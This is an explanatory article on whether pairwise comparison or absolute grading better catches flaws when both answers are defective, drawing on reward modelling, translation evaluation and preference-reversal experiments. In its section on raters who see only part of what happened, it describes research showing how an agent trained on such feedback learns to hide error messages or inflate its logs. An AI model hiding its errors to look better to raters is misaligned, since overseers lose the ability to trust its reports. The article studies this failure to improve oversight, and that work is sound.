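# Pairwise comparison versus absolute grading when both answers contain flaws

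## What raters are asked to do, and what makes a flaw visible or hidden

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. In absolute grading, the rater scores each answer separately against a fixed scale or standard. Examiners, translation researchers and companies that train AI systems use both methods. The rater may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model standing in for a person. Judging is easy with either method when only one answer is sound, but harder with a flawed pair, in which each answer has at least one real defect.

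Suppose an adult asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets are safe to take in a day. The correct answer, according to the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, is one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. Answer A reads: "Take 1 or 2 tabelts, then 4 hours atleast you wait. In 24 hours not more then 8 is alowed." Answer B reads: "Take one or two tablets at a time, leaving at least four hours between doses, up to a maximum of twelve in 24 hours." Answer A is correct despite its clumsy wording and four spelling mistakes, while Answer B is well written but gives a daily limit that is 50% too high.

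When both answers contain flaws, what determines which one raters choose? Do they prefer an answer whose error most readers miss to one whose error everyone sees? And which method reveals more of the flaws, pairwise comparison or absolute grading?

### What each format records

A forced-choice comparison, which allows no tie, records only which of the two answers the rater picked. A rater who does not know the limit for paracetamol will probably pick B, and the data will look the same as if a pharmacist had noticed the overdose and still preferred B. Many formats offer more options. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) let raters call two responses equal. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) used a five-step scale, from much better on one side to much better on the other. *Learning When to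 Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) also gave raters a label for pairs in which both responses are bad. Of these options, only that label can record that neither answer is acceptable, but it also covers items the rater cannot judge, and it does not identify what is wrong. Raters in that study had a reference answer and were told to put correctness before style. If the reference answer included the NHS limit, they would presumably pick A.

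Bansal and colleagues also collected grades from 1 to 7, one response at a time. On that scale, a rater who misses the dose might give A a 4 and B a 6, and a rater who catches it might give B a 1. Unlike a choice between two answers, grades show how far each one falls short of the top. But raters use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements on a five-point scale, the harshest rater's mean score was 2.30 and the most generous rater's was 3.65. One rater used the two end points 10% of the time, and another used them 81% of the time. So a single 4 for answer A means little to someone who doesn't know how that rater grades. Raters also differ in how they compare pairs. In the same study, one rater never declared a tie, and another did so in about a quarter of pairs.

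A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, often with points attached. The one in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) gives 0 to 2 points in each of several domains. An unsafe treatment recommendation earns 0, and a clear explanation in lay terms with an empathetic tone earns 2 for communication. A shorter version with only two criteria, safe dosing and clear explanation, might give answer A 2 points for dosing and 1 for explanation, and answer B 0 and 2. A then wins by a point, provided the rater knows that twelve tablets are too many. A rater who doesn't know this would give B full marks. A rubric can supply that knowledge by stating the limit ("no more than eight tablets in 24 hours"), but only for errors its writer foresaw, and sometimes the rater still misses them. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers,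 describes a Polish test in which a model judge had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given the same three judgments 8 to 37 points and failed them all for cardinal errors.

In error marking, the rater marks each error and its severity, and the score comes from the marks. The practice is most developed in translation. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the main variants. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories, and the rater adds an overall score from 0 to 100 at the end. Severity in these schemes depends on how the error affects meaning. Song and colleagues define a major error as one that significantly alters the meaning of the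 source text, and a minor error as one that is noticeable but doesn't significantly alter the meaning.

WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, turns the errors that automatic systems predict into a score by starting from 100 and taking off 2.5 points for each minor error and 10 for each major one. Under these weights, paracetamol answer A loses 10 points for four misspellings and answer B loses 10 for one wrong dose, so they tie at 90. If the rater also marks A's odd word order, A drops to 87.5 and loses. If the rater overlooks the dose, B gets 100. WMT designed these weights for translations, not medical advice, so it would be unfair to blame them for the tie. Still, someone has to decide how much each error counts before a list of errors can produce a verdict. Anyone who reads the list later can see that B's one error was the dose and weigh it again.

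### How many answers the rater sees, and what the rater reports

Debates about comparison and grading tend to conflate two decisions. The first is whether the rater sees one answer or two at once, and the second is whether the rater reports a choice, a score or a list of errors. Side-by-side presentation means showing two answers together, whatever the rater reports. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi's tool for running translation evaluations, the two decisions are separate settings. A researcher can pick plain 0-to-100 scoring, MQM or ESA, and then show the outputs singly or in parallel.

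Song and colleagues tried three of the combinations on the same translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two shown together, and choosing between two without marking errors. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows several translations side by side and keeps the error marks and the final score. The table shows where these designs fall. Rubric grading belongs in the row for scores.

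| What the rater reports | One answer in view | Two or more answers in view |
|---|---|---|
| A choice | No preference is possible; the nearest thing is a yes-or-no verdict | Pairwise comparison: choices in Bansal and colleagues, relative ranking in Song and colleagues |
| A score | Absolute grading: 1-to-7 ratings in Bansal and colleagues | Each answer scored beside its rivals: final scores in *Contrastive ESA* |
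| A list of errors | Ordinary error marking: single-translation MQM in Song and colleagues | Side-by-side error marking: two-translation MQM in Song and colleagues, error marks in *Contrastive ESA* |

The conclusions an experiment supports depend on which combinations of presentation and question it tests. Bansal and colleagues compared grades for single responses with choices between two, so the number of responses shown and the question asked changed together. Their human raters' grades and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, a figure pushed up by counting a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. The design cannot separate the effect of seeing a second response from the effect of being asked a different question. The two MQM settings in Song and colleagues come closer to isolating presentation, since the task is the same and only the number of translations changes.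 However, they collected the single-translation marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.

*Contrastive ESA* gives three reasons to expect presentation to matter by itself: finding a mistake in one translation helps the rater find mistakes in another, seeing the range of possible translations makes the assessment more objective, and the rater reads the shared context only once. The paracetamol pair illustrates the first reason. A rater who reads B alone has no particular reason to doubt the number twelve, but one who also sees "8" in A learns that at least one answer must be wrong, though not which. Whether noticing the discrepancy affects the data depends on the response the rater has to give, because a rater who has to mark errors has a reason to look up the limit, while one who only has to click on A or B can let it go.

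Comparison may also exaggerate minor differences in tone or style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that this happens because the rater has to report the difference between the answers. Answer A's misspellings look worse next to B's clean prose than they would alone. A second answer could therefore help a rater find the wrong dose and also make the misspellings count for more.

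### Visible, hidden and shared flaws

A visible flaw is a defect that most raters notice on an ordinary reading, such as a spelling mistake, a refusal or a blank. A hidden flaw is one that most raters miss unless they check, such as a false claim in fluent prose. A flaw's detection rate is the share of readings in which the rater notices it. Answer A's flaws are visible, and answer B's flaw is hidden.

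The same error can be plain to one reader and invisible to another. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write deliberately faulty answers to 40 everyday questions. Raters compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Crowd workers' judgments gave correct but misspelt answers a rating of 1041 and well-spelt answers with several major factual errors 1025. By the Elo formula, that gap gives the correct answer an expected score of only about 52%. Among raters with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, the ratings were 1138 and 892, which raises the expected score to about 80%, though these raters judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for the difference. One of the answers with major errors recommended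 ten cups of coffee a day against stress, which is recognisably bad advice even without a master's degree, so some of the crowd workers were probably skimming.

In medicine, noticing a flaw depends more on the rater's knowledge. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked four physicians to assess 150 answers from a language model, and 44% were rated low in accuracy. Lay readers, who did not know where the answers came from, found the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and easier to understand (4.56 against 4.32 on a five-point scale).

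Good writing seems to help hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that readers are more likely to believe a statement when it is made confidently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, the same features that led them to miss errors. If so, a rater who misses the dose error in answer B, and so deducts nothing for it, may also give B extra credit for the polish that helped hide it.

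How easily people notice a flaw is separate from how much harm it does. A misspelling is easy to see and a wrong publication date in a footnote is hard to see, but both are usually harmless. A refusal is obvious, and it may do the reader serious harm or none. The dangerous flaws are those that do serious harm but that few people notice, and one wrong word can be enough. Patients with autoimmune diseases take the drug methotrexate once a week. If an answer says "daily" instead of "weekly", the sentence still reads well. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, a 2020 notice in the British bulletin *Drug Safety Update*, lists 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing in the UK since 2006, and some overdoses were fatal. Severity labels such as "major" and "minor" are meant to record harm, but raters can label only the errors they notice.

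A shared flaw is a defect that both answers contain. If A had also said twelve tablets, a choice between the two could not have recorded the overdose, however expert the rater, unless the format had a label for pairs that are both bad. Two real chatbots shared a flaw in a test by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, which put 55 questions about HIV medicines to five chatbots in March 2026. When asked how to combine the drug rilpivirine with antacids, ChatGPT recommended a gap of two hours and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, more than two, but the pharmacists' reference answer required four. Doubao's answers scored higher for clarity across the whole test (4.87 against ChatGPT's 3.91 out of 5), so a rater comparing the two might well have preferred Doubao's, and the record would not have shown that both intervals were wrong.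 A grader who knew the correct interval could have marked both answers down by grading them separately.

### Where the formats are used

Translation evaluation relies on error marking. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), MQM and ESA are the de facto gold standards in WMT's evaluation campaigns. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations at once, which its organisers called one of the year's largest changes. Examiners mostly mark against a rubric or mark scheme. The alternative, comparative judgement, builds a scale of quality from many pairwise comparisons of students' work. *SoK* notes a difficulty with using it in law, where examiners must give reasons and a ranking alone provides none. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares the two approaches on language model output, using rubrics that deduct points as well as award them. Public chatbot leaderboards commonly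 use pairwise choices, which the organisers convert into Elo or similar ratings.

Raters' judgements have their widest effect when they are used for training. A reward model learns from them to score any answer. If the judgements are grades, it learns to predict the grade; if they are choices, it learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then use those scores to train another model to produce more high-scoring answers. If raters keep picking answers like B, the reward model learns to prefer fluent text, and its data contain nothing about the dose. Ties can be left out of the data altogether. Bansal and colleagues dropped every pair that raters had called equal because their training method for choices cannot learn from such pairs, so a rater who found A and B equally poor would have contributed nothing.

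Pairs in which both answers are flawed become common when the questions are hard. If 44% of answers are poor, as in the sample from Shekar and colleagues, and answers fail independently, both will be poor in about 19% of pairs. At a failure rate of 80%, the share is 64%. Assuming independence underestimates the share, however, because failures cluster on difficult questions. If no answers fail on the easy half of the questions and 88% fail on the hard half, the average is still 44%, but both answers are poor in 39% of all pairs. Those pairs all come from the hard half, where raters are also least likely to know the right answer.

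## Theory: what a choice records and what it loses

Reward models and leaderboards turn choices into scores by a method that goes back to work the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published in 1927. Thurstone supposed that the strength of the impression an object makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. Someone asked which of two weights is heavier, or which of two handwriting samples is better, picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the two typical impressions are, the more often the choice changes when the comparison is repeated, so the share of choices each object wins shows how far apart they are.

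Let sA and sB be the typical values of answers A and B, σA and σB the spread of the impressions they make, and ρ the correlation between those impressions. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment is then:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (sA − sB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The most widely used version, Case 5, assumes equal spreads and no correlation. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve:

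P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scored answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

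### Why a bad pair can look like a good one

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant c to both leaves that difference unchanged, since (rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB. Scores of 9 and 8 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 2 and 1. The constant can also differ from question to question, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so an answer about paracetamol and one about Roman history that both score 3 need not be equally good.

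A shared flaw has the same effect as the constant. If both paracetamol answers contained the overdose and a pharmacist took 5 points off each, the gap between them would not change. Asking a thousand more pharmacists to choose would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not reveal the error. In practice the error might affect the choices slightly, because a pharmacist who sees two dangerous answers may stop caring about the spelling and choose almost at random. But two equally good answers would also split the vote, so a split would not by itself show that both answers were dangerous.

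When a reward model picks the best of a system's many drafts, the winner may be only the least bad one, as Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32.

### What ties, strength labels and anchors restore

Allowing ties adds information about closeness. The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1970, in a formula that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* sets out:

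P(A beats B) = πA / (πA + πB + ν√(πAπB))

Each π is an answer's strength, equal to exp(r), and ν reflects how readily raters declare ties. Ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal. Multiplying both strengths by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, because the number cancels, so a tie between two terrible answers looks the same as a tie between two excellent ones.

Real ties broadly fit this account. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from users' votes, tended to be less frequent when the winner's margin was larger (a correlation of −0.575). Closeness probably doesn't fully explain ties, since *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that rating systems predicted votes slightly better when they ignored draws.

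Strength-of-preference labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", can record the size of the gap between two answers, depending on how the labels are defined. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models. However, a label defined this way measures how many people agree rather than how much better the answer is. If three quarters of people would prefer a fluent answer that recommends an overdose to a misspelt answer that gives the correct dose, the first answer is correctly labelled "slightly better" under this definition. Developers may also leave the extra detail unused. According to Liu and colleagues, the team behind the Llama 3 models collected four levels of preference, merged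 the top two for training and discarded the rest.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) want labels that measure how important an improvement is. They compare removing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose either improvement, so both produce win rates near 100% and the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Raters valued replacing a useless error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34, and a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13. Raters said that naming a price took only about 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice.

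Models trained on these prices predicted prices for new pairs with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices, which is unsurprising because only the first kind had seen any prices. In a better test, raters said which of two whole models they preferred, when the models differed on only three questions. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. But a price still measures only the difference between two answers. A rater would pay nothing to swap one overdose for another, so the price doesn't reflect the flaw they share.

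The scale needs a fixed point to recover the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. Rho and Lee add an option to reject every answer and fix its score at zero. The probability that raters choose an answer with score r is then exp(r) divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(r) over all the answers. If a good pair has scores of 2 and 1 and a bad pair has scores of −1 and −2, the better answer wins 73% of the time in both pairs without the extra option. With it, raters reject both answers 9% of the time for the good pair and 67% of the time for the bad pair.

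An anchor answer of known quality serves the same purpose. If experts have established that answer C is just acceptable, comparing A and B with C shows whether each is above or below that level. The "reject all" threshold is less fixed. Rho and Lee expect people to demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. Neither method helps if raters don't notice the flaws in the answers.

### An illustration: raters who miss some flaws

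The Bradley-Terry model treats a lopsided vote as a sign of a large difference in quality. This can work well for a single person with stable preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that, with enough repeated comparisons, the model recovers how much that person values each answer, up to a constant. It also warns that this is less clear when the choices come from a mixture of people. A group of raters who notice different things is one such mixture.

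The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Answer A has a flaw of severity 1 that raters notice with probability 0.9, like the misspellings in the paracetamol example. Answer B has a flaw of severity 5 that they notice with probability 0.2, like the wrong dose. Raters deduct points only for flaws they notice, and they notice the two flaws independently. They choose the answer with the smaller deduction, or toss a coin if they notice nothing.

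| What the rater notices | Share of raters | Deduction from A | Deduction from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's flaw | 72% | 1 | 0 | B |
| Both flaws | 18% | 1 | 5 | A |
| Only B's flaw | 2% | 0 | 5 | A |
| Neither flaw | 8% | 0 | 0 | Coin toss |

B wins 72% of choices outright and another 4% by coin toss, for a total of 76%. If the same raters grade the answers, A loses 0.9 points on average (0.9 × 1) and B loses 1.0 (0.2 × 5), so A comes first. Making B's flaw a hundred times worse would raise B's average deduction to 100 points but leave its win rate at 76%.

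More generally, B can win only when the rater misses its flaw, which happens with probability 1 − q if q is the flaw's detection rate. B then wins in the 90% of cases where the rater sees A's flaw and in half of the other 10%, so its share of choices is 0.95(1 − q). B loses most comparisons only when q exceeds about 0.47, but it gets the lower average grade once q exceeds 0.18. Between those values, B wins most comparisons despite its lower average grade, because the average depends on how bad raters think a flaw is as well as how often they notice it.

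The result depends little on whether people catch the two kinds of error independently. B wins 75% of choices if everyone who catches the dose error also catches the misspellings, and 80% if the two groups overlap as little as possible.

Strength labels would put A first if raters could report the exact difference in deductions, because that difference averages 0.1 points in A's favour. A coarse scale might put B first. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2, and raters use the stronger label whenever they notice the overdose, B leads by an average of 0.32, because the scale records a difference of 4 or 5 points as only 2. Comparing each answer with a flawless one would not help either. B would win 40% of the time, since most raters see nothing wrong with B or the flawless answer, and A would win only 5%.

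The Bradley-Terry model also does not fit these raters. Under it, A's and B's results against the anchor imply that B should beat A 93% of the time, but the true figure is 76%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. So the scores of A and B would depend partly on how often each had faced the anchor.

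Showing answers side by side can change the outcome by changing what raters notice. If the "8" in answer A leads more raters to check the "twelve" in answer B, and q rises to an assumed 0.6, B wins only 38% of choices and its average deduction rises to 3.0. The table below shows how often five raters would put each answer first, by majority vote or by average grade.

| What five raters report | Detection rate of B's flaw: 0.2 | Detection rate of B's flaw: 0.6 |
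|---|---|---|
| A choice | A first 9%, B first 91% | A first 72%, B first 28% |
| A grade for each answer | A first 43%, level 24%, B first 33% | A first 94%, level 5%, B first 1% |

In this example, choosing between the answers with both in view works better than grading them one at a time, if seeing the second answer raises detection as much as assumed. Grading with both in view works best.

### Why more comparisons do not recover the average

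Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that more data can't in general make up for the missing severities. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as which flaws the rater happened to notice. With unlimited comparisons of randomly selected pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Training on numerical grades by least squares instead recovers each answer's average grade.

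The two rankings agree if ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. In the illustration they scatter differently, because A nearly always loses 1 point, while B usually loses nothing and occasionally loses 5. Under Thurstone's model, the two rankings can't disagree about a pair of answers. The model assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which is symmetrical, so the answer with the higher average always wins most of the choices, even if the spreads differ. But hidden flaws produce lopsided ratings, with many full marks and a few very low ones.

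Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method of analysing comparisons can always recover the ranking by averages. In the illustration, if the severity of B's flaw fell from 5 to 2, every rater would still make the same choice, because 2 is still more than 1. But B's average deduction would fall to 0.4, which would put B ahead of A. The same choices can therefore occur with opposite rankings. Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result for whole models. If one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style, knowing who won each question does not settle which model is better overall.

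Averages also have a weakness, because a few extreme ratings can decide them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If 2% of raters wrongly believed that a correct answer was lethal and each took off 50 points, they would lower its average by one point. In a vote, the same raters would count for 2% however strongly they felt.

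They propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. Answer B would then have a wide range, indicating that raters disagree and that someone should look at the answer. They tested the idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 32% of these prompts when it used average scores, and on 13% when it used the bottom of the range.

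### When grades lose their advantage

Averages help only when there are enough grades. A single rater who grades both answers grades B higher 72% of the time and A higher 20% of the time, which is hardly different from a single choice. Even with five raters, A comes first less than half the time, as the table shows. The averages in the illustration differ by only 0.1 points, and individual grades vary so much that it would take about 1,600 raters for this gap to reach twice its standard error. It would take fewer if the flaw were more severe.

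The scale must also have room for the worst errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater can deduct at most 4 points. B's average deduction then falls from 1.0 to 0.8, which ranks B above A, whose average deduction is 0.9. If no rater notices B's flaw, B wins by a wide margin under both methods. Raters choose it 95% of the time and deduct no points from it, while A still loses 0.9. Error marking would not help, because raters can't mark an error they haven't noticed.

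### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when developers train a system on the choices of raters who cannot see everything it did. In their model, a rater sees some evidence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates how good the outcome was. The rater then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using these estimates in place of the true values. Training on those choices produces the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

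In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package. The rater reads only the log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped installing it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. A rater who considers hiding unlikely will prefer this log to one with a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

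The main theorem compares the behaviour that is really best with the behaviour that raters' choices reward most. It assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. If neither behaviour is best by the other's standard, the rewarded one must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better to raters than the truly best behaviour does, and they overestimate it by more on average. In "overjustification", it reduces raters' underestimation at the cost of real performance, as when an agent fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it installed something. Answer B, with its confident overdose, resembles deceptive inflation, and a correct answer padded with pages of reassurance would resemble overjustification.

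Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know exactly what raters believed. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine the true values up to a constant and an "ambiguity", which consists of changes in value that cancel out under every belief the raters hold. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. From the choices, developers can therefore learn only an average value for the two cases, and a system could assign a high value to suppressing errors without contradicting any rater. In another example, the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations in which the ordinary method never found the best behaviour. A method that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

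Grades would not solve the problem, because a grader also reports how good the answer seems. They could determine the constant, but they contain no more information than comparisons do about what the rater failed to see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a theoretical follow-up, models feedback as a numerical evaluation and still finds an ambiguity. Lang and Forré assume that people judge by features, such as whether a dose is correct or an answer is well written. A developer who knew that a rater had mistaken twelve tablets for the correct dose could attribute the rater's approval to correctness rather than to the number twelve.

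For this to work in general, the raters' beliefs have to vary enough to separate the features. If raters believe that every fluent answer is correct and every clumsy one is wrong, their feedback cannot show how much they value correctness and how much they value fluency. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest using the internal representations of large AI models instead.

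### The statistical case for comparisons

Comparison has an advantage when graders differ in strictness. In the study of aesthetic judgements described earlier, the harshest and most generous raters' average scores were 1.35 points apart, more than ten times the gap between A and B in the illustration. If a harsh rater grades one answer and a generous rater grades the other, the difference in grades may reflect the raters more than the answers. In a comparison, the same rater judges both answers, so strictness cancels. It also cancels if each rater grades both answers and the analyst subtracts one grade from the other, but subtraction does not correct for some raters using more of the scale than others.

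Against this, grades seem to contain strictly more information. Anyone with two grades can work out which answer did better, while nobody can work out two grades from a choice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, reply that this argument assumes people compare things by first grading them. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numerical answers, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Five of the tasks had known correct answers:

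| Task | Mistakes when comparing | Mistakes when scoring | Median time to compare | Median time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of misspelt words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

People who compared answers made fewer mistakes in every task and took less time than people who scored them. Signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a faint signal from noise, also predicts that forced choice is more accurate. But a comparison has only two possible results, while a score can take many values, so scoring may still give better estimates once all the judgements are combined.

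Shah and colleagues prove how much error each method leaves when n judgements are spread evenly over d items. With scores, the best achievable average squared error per item, in the worst case, is dσc²/n, where σc² is the variance of the noise in the scores. With comparisons, the error is proportional to d/n times the variance of the comparison noise, times a factor that depends on the range of the true values. More judgements therefore reduce both errors at the same rate. Which method is better depends on how noisy each one is and on the range of the true values, as the later paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms.

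The theorem is too loose to settle most practical cases. Its upper bound guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when the variance of the noise in scores is more than 80 times that in comparisons. Shah and colleagues more usefully recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

The researchers also combined the judgements of five people at a time on three of the tasks. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For misspelt words, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. However, before measuring the squared error, the researchers stretched every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as the true values did. This supplied the top and bottom of the scale, which comparisons alone cannot provide, so the results don't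 test whether comparisons can show that all the items are bad.

The misspelling task is the closest of the seven to judging flawed answers, but every misspelling counted the same, so participants never had to weigh four misspellings against one dangerous dose. A pilot test for choosing a method of judging medical answers would need to include both kinds of flaw, because a method that is accurate for misspellings may still miss a dangerous dose.

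## Psychology experiments on choosing between imperfect options

Since the early 1990s, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how people weigh one kind of defect against another, mostly with goods and job candidates rather than answers. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but when each student saw only one, the smaller dictionary drew higher offers.

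The evidence that students preferred the smaller dictionary was weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The evidence was strong for the preference for the larger one and for the reversal between the two conditions. Every student named a price, so the conditions differed only in how many dictionaries each student saw, whereas Bansal and colleagues compared grades with choices.

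### Defects that are easy to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is worse than an intact one. Students who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they gave that difference more weight. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) adds that yes-or-no defects, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to judge alone, because people know both possibilities and which is worse.

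They also tested how much background knowledge matters. Each of 294 students saw one foreign applicant's score on an exam the student had never heard of, then rated the applicant's potential from 0 to 10.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Also that the average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
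| Also that scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam rated the best possible score only 0.7 points above the worst, while those who knew the range of scores rated it 5.3 points above. Graders who use absolute ratings without a known standard can therefore miss large differences in quality, even when they have read the relevant number and care about it.

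Hsee found the same pattern in hiring. Students proposed salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in an invented language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200, while students who saw only one offered the experienced candidate $26,800 and the other $32,700. The students knew what a 3.0 meant at their own university, but not whether 70 programs was impressive.

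In the most useful experiment for designing grading tasks, Hsee varied what 202 students knew about two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Hsee told all the students that less distortion means better sound, and told some of them that most players have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

| What students knew and saw | Offer for the clearer player | Offer for the larger player |
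|---|---|---|
| No range given, one player in view | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, both in view | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one player in view | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both in view | $222 | $186 |

Once students learned the range from one sentence of background information, they preferred the clearer player whether or not they could see the other one, so the reversal disappeared. A rubric that gives the safe dose may prevent the same reversal when someone grades answers, and it has an advantage over a second answer, which might contain the wrong dose too.

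### Broken saucers

The larger dictionary was better in one way and worse in another, so students could reasonably disagree about its value. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, avoided this problem with two sets of dinnerware, which he described to 104 students. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set.

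Students who saw only one set offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. The larger set's nine broken pieces, which a buyer could throw away, lowered offers for it by more than a quarter, but only when students had no other set to compare it with.

The finding that people put a lower price on the larger set when they see it alone has replicated well. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk by a team that repeated Hsee's studies with 403 people, reports a gap of 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. The team found weaker support for the claim that people prefer the better option when they see both. The evidence that people overweight obvious defects when judging options separately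 is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparison corrects the problem.

By analogy, a grader might give a short answer with 24 correct statements a higher mark than a long one with the same 24, seven more correct statements and nine errors. This could be the right decision, because a reader may be unable to tell which statements are false, whereas a buyer can see which saucers are broken. If one of the errors is a dangerously high dose of paracetamol, the seven extra facts hardly make up for it.

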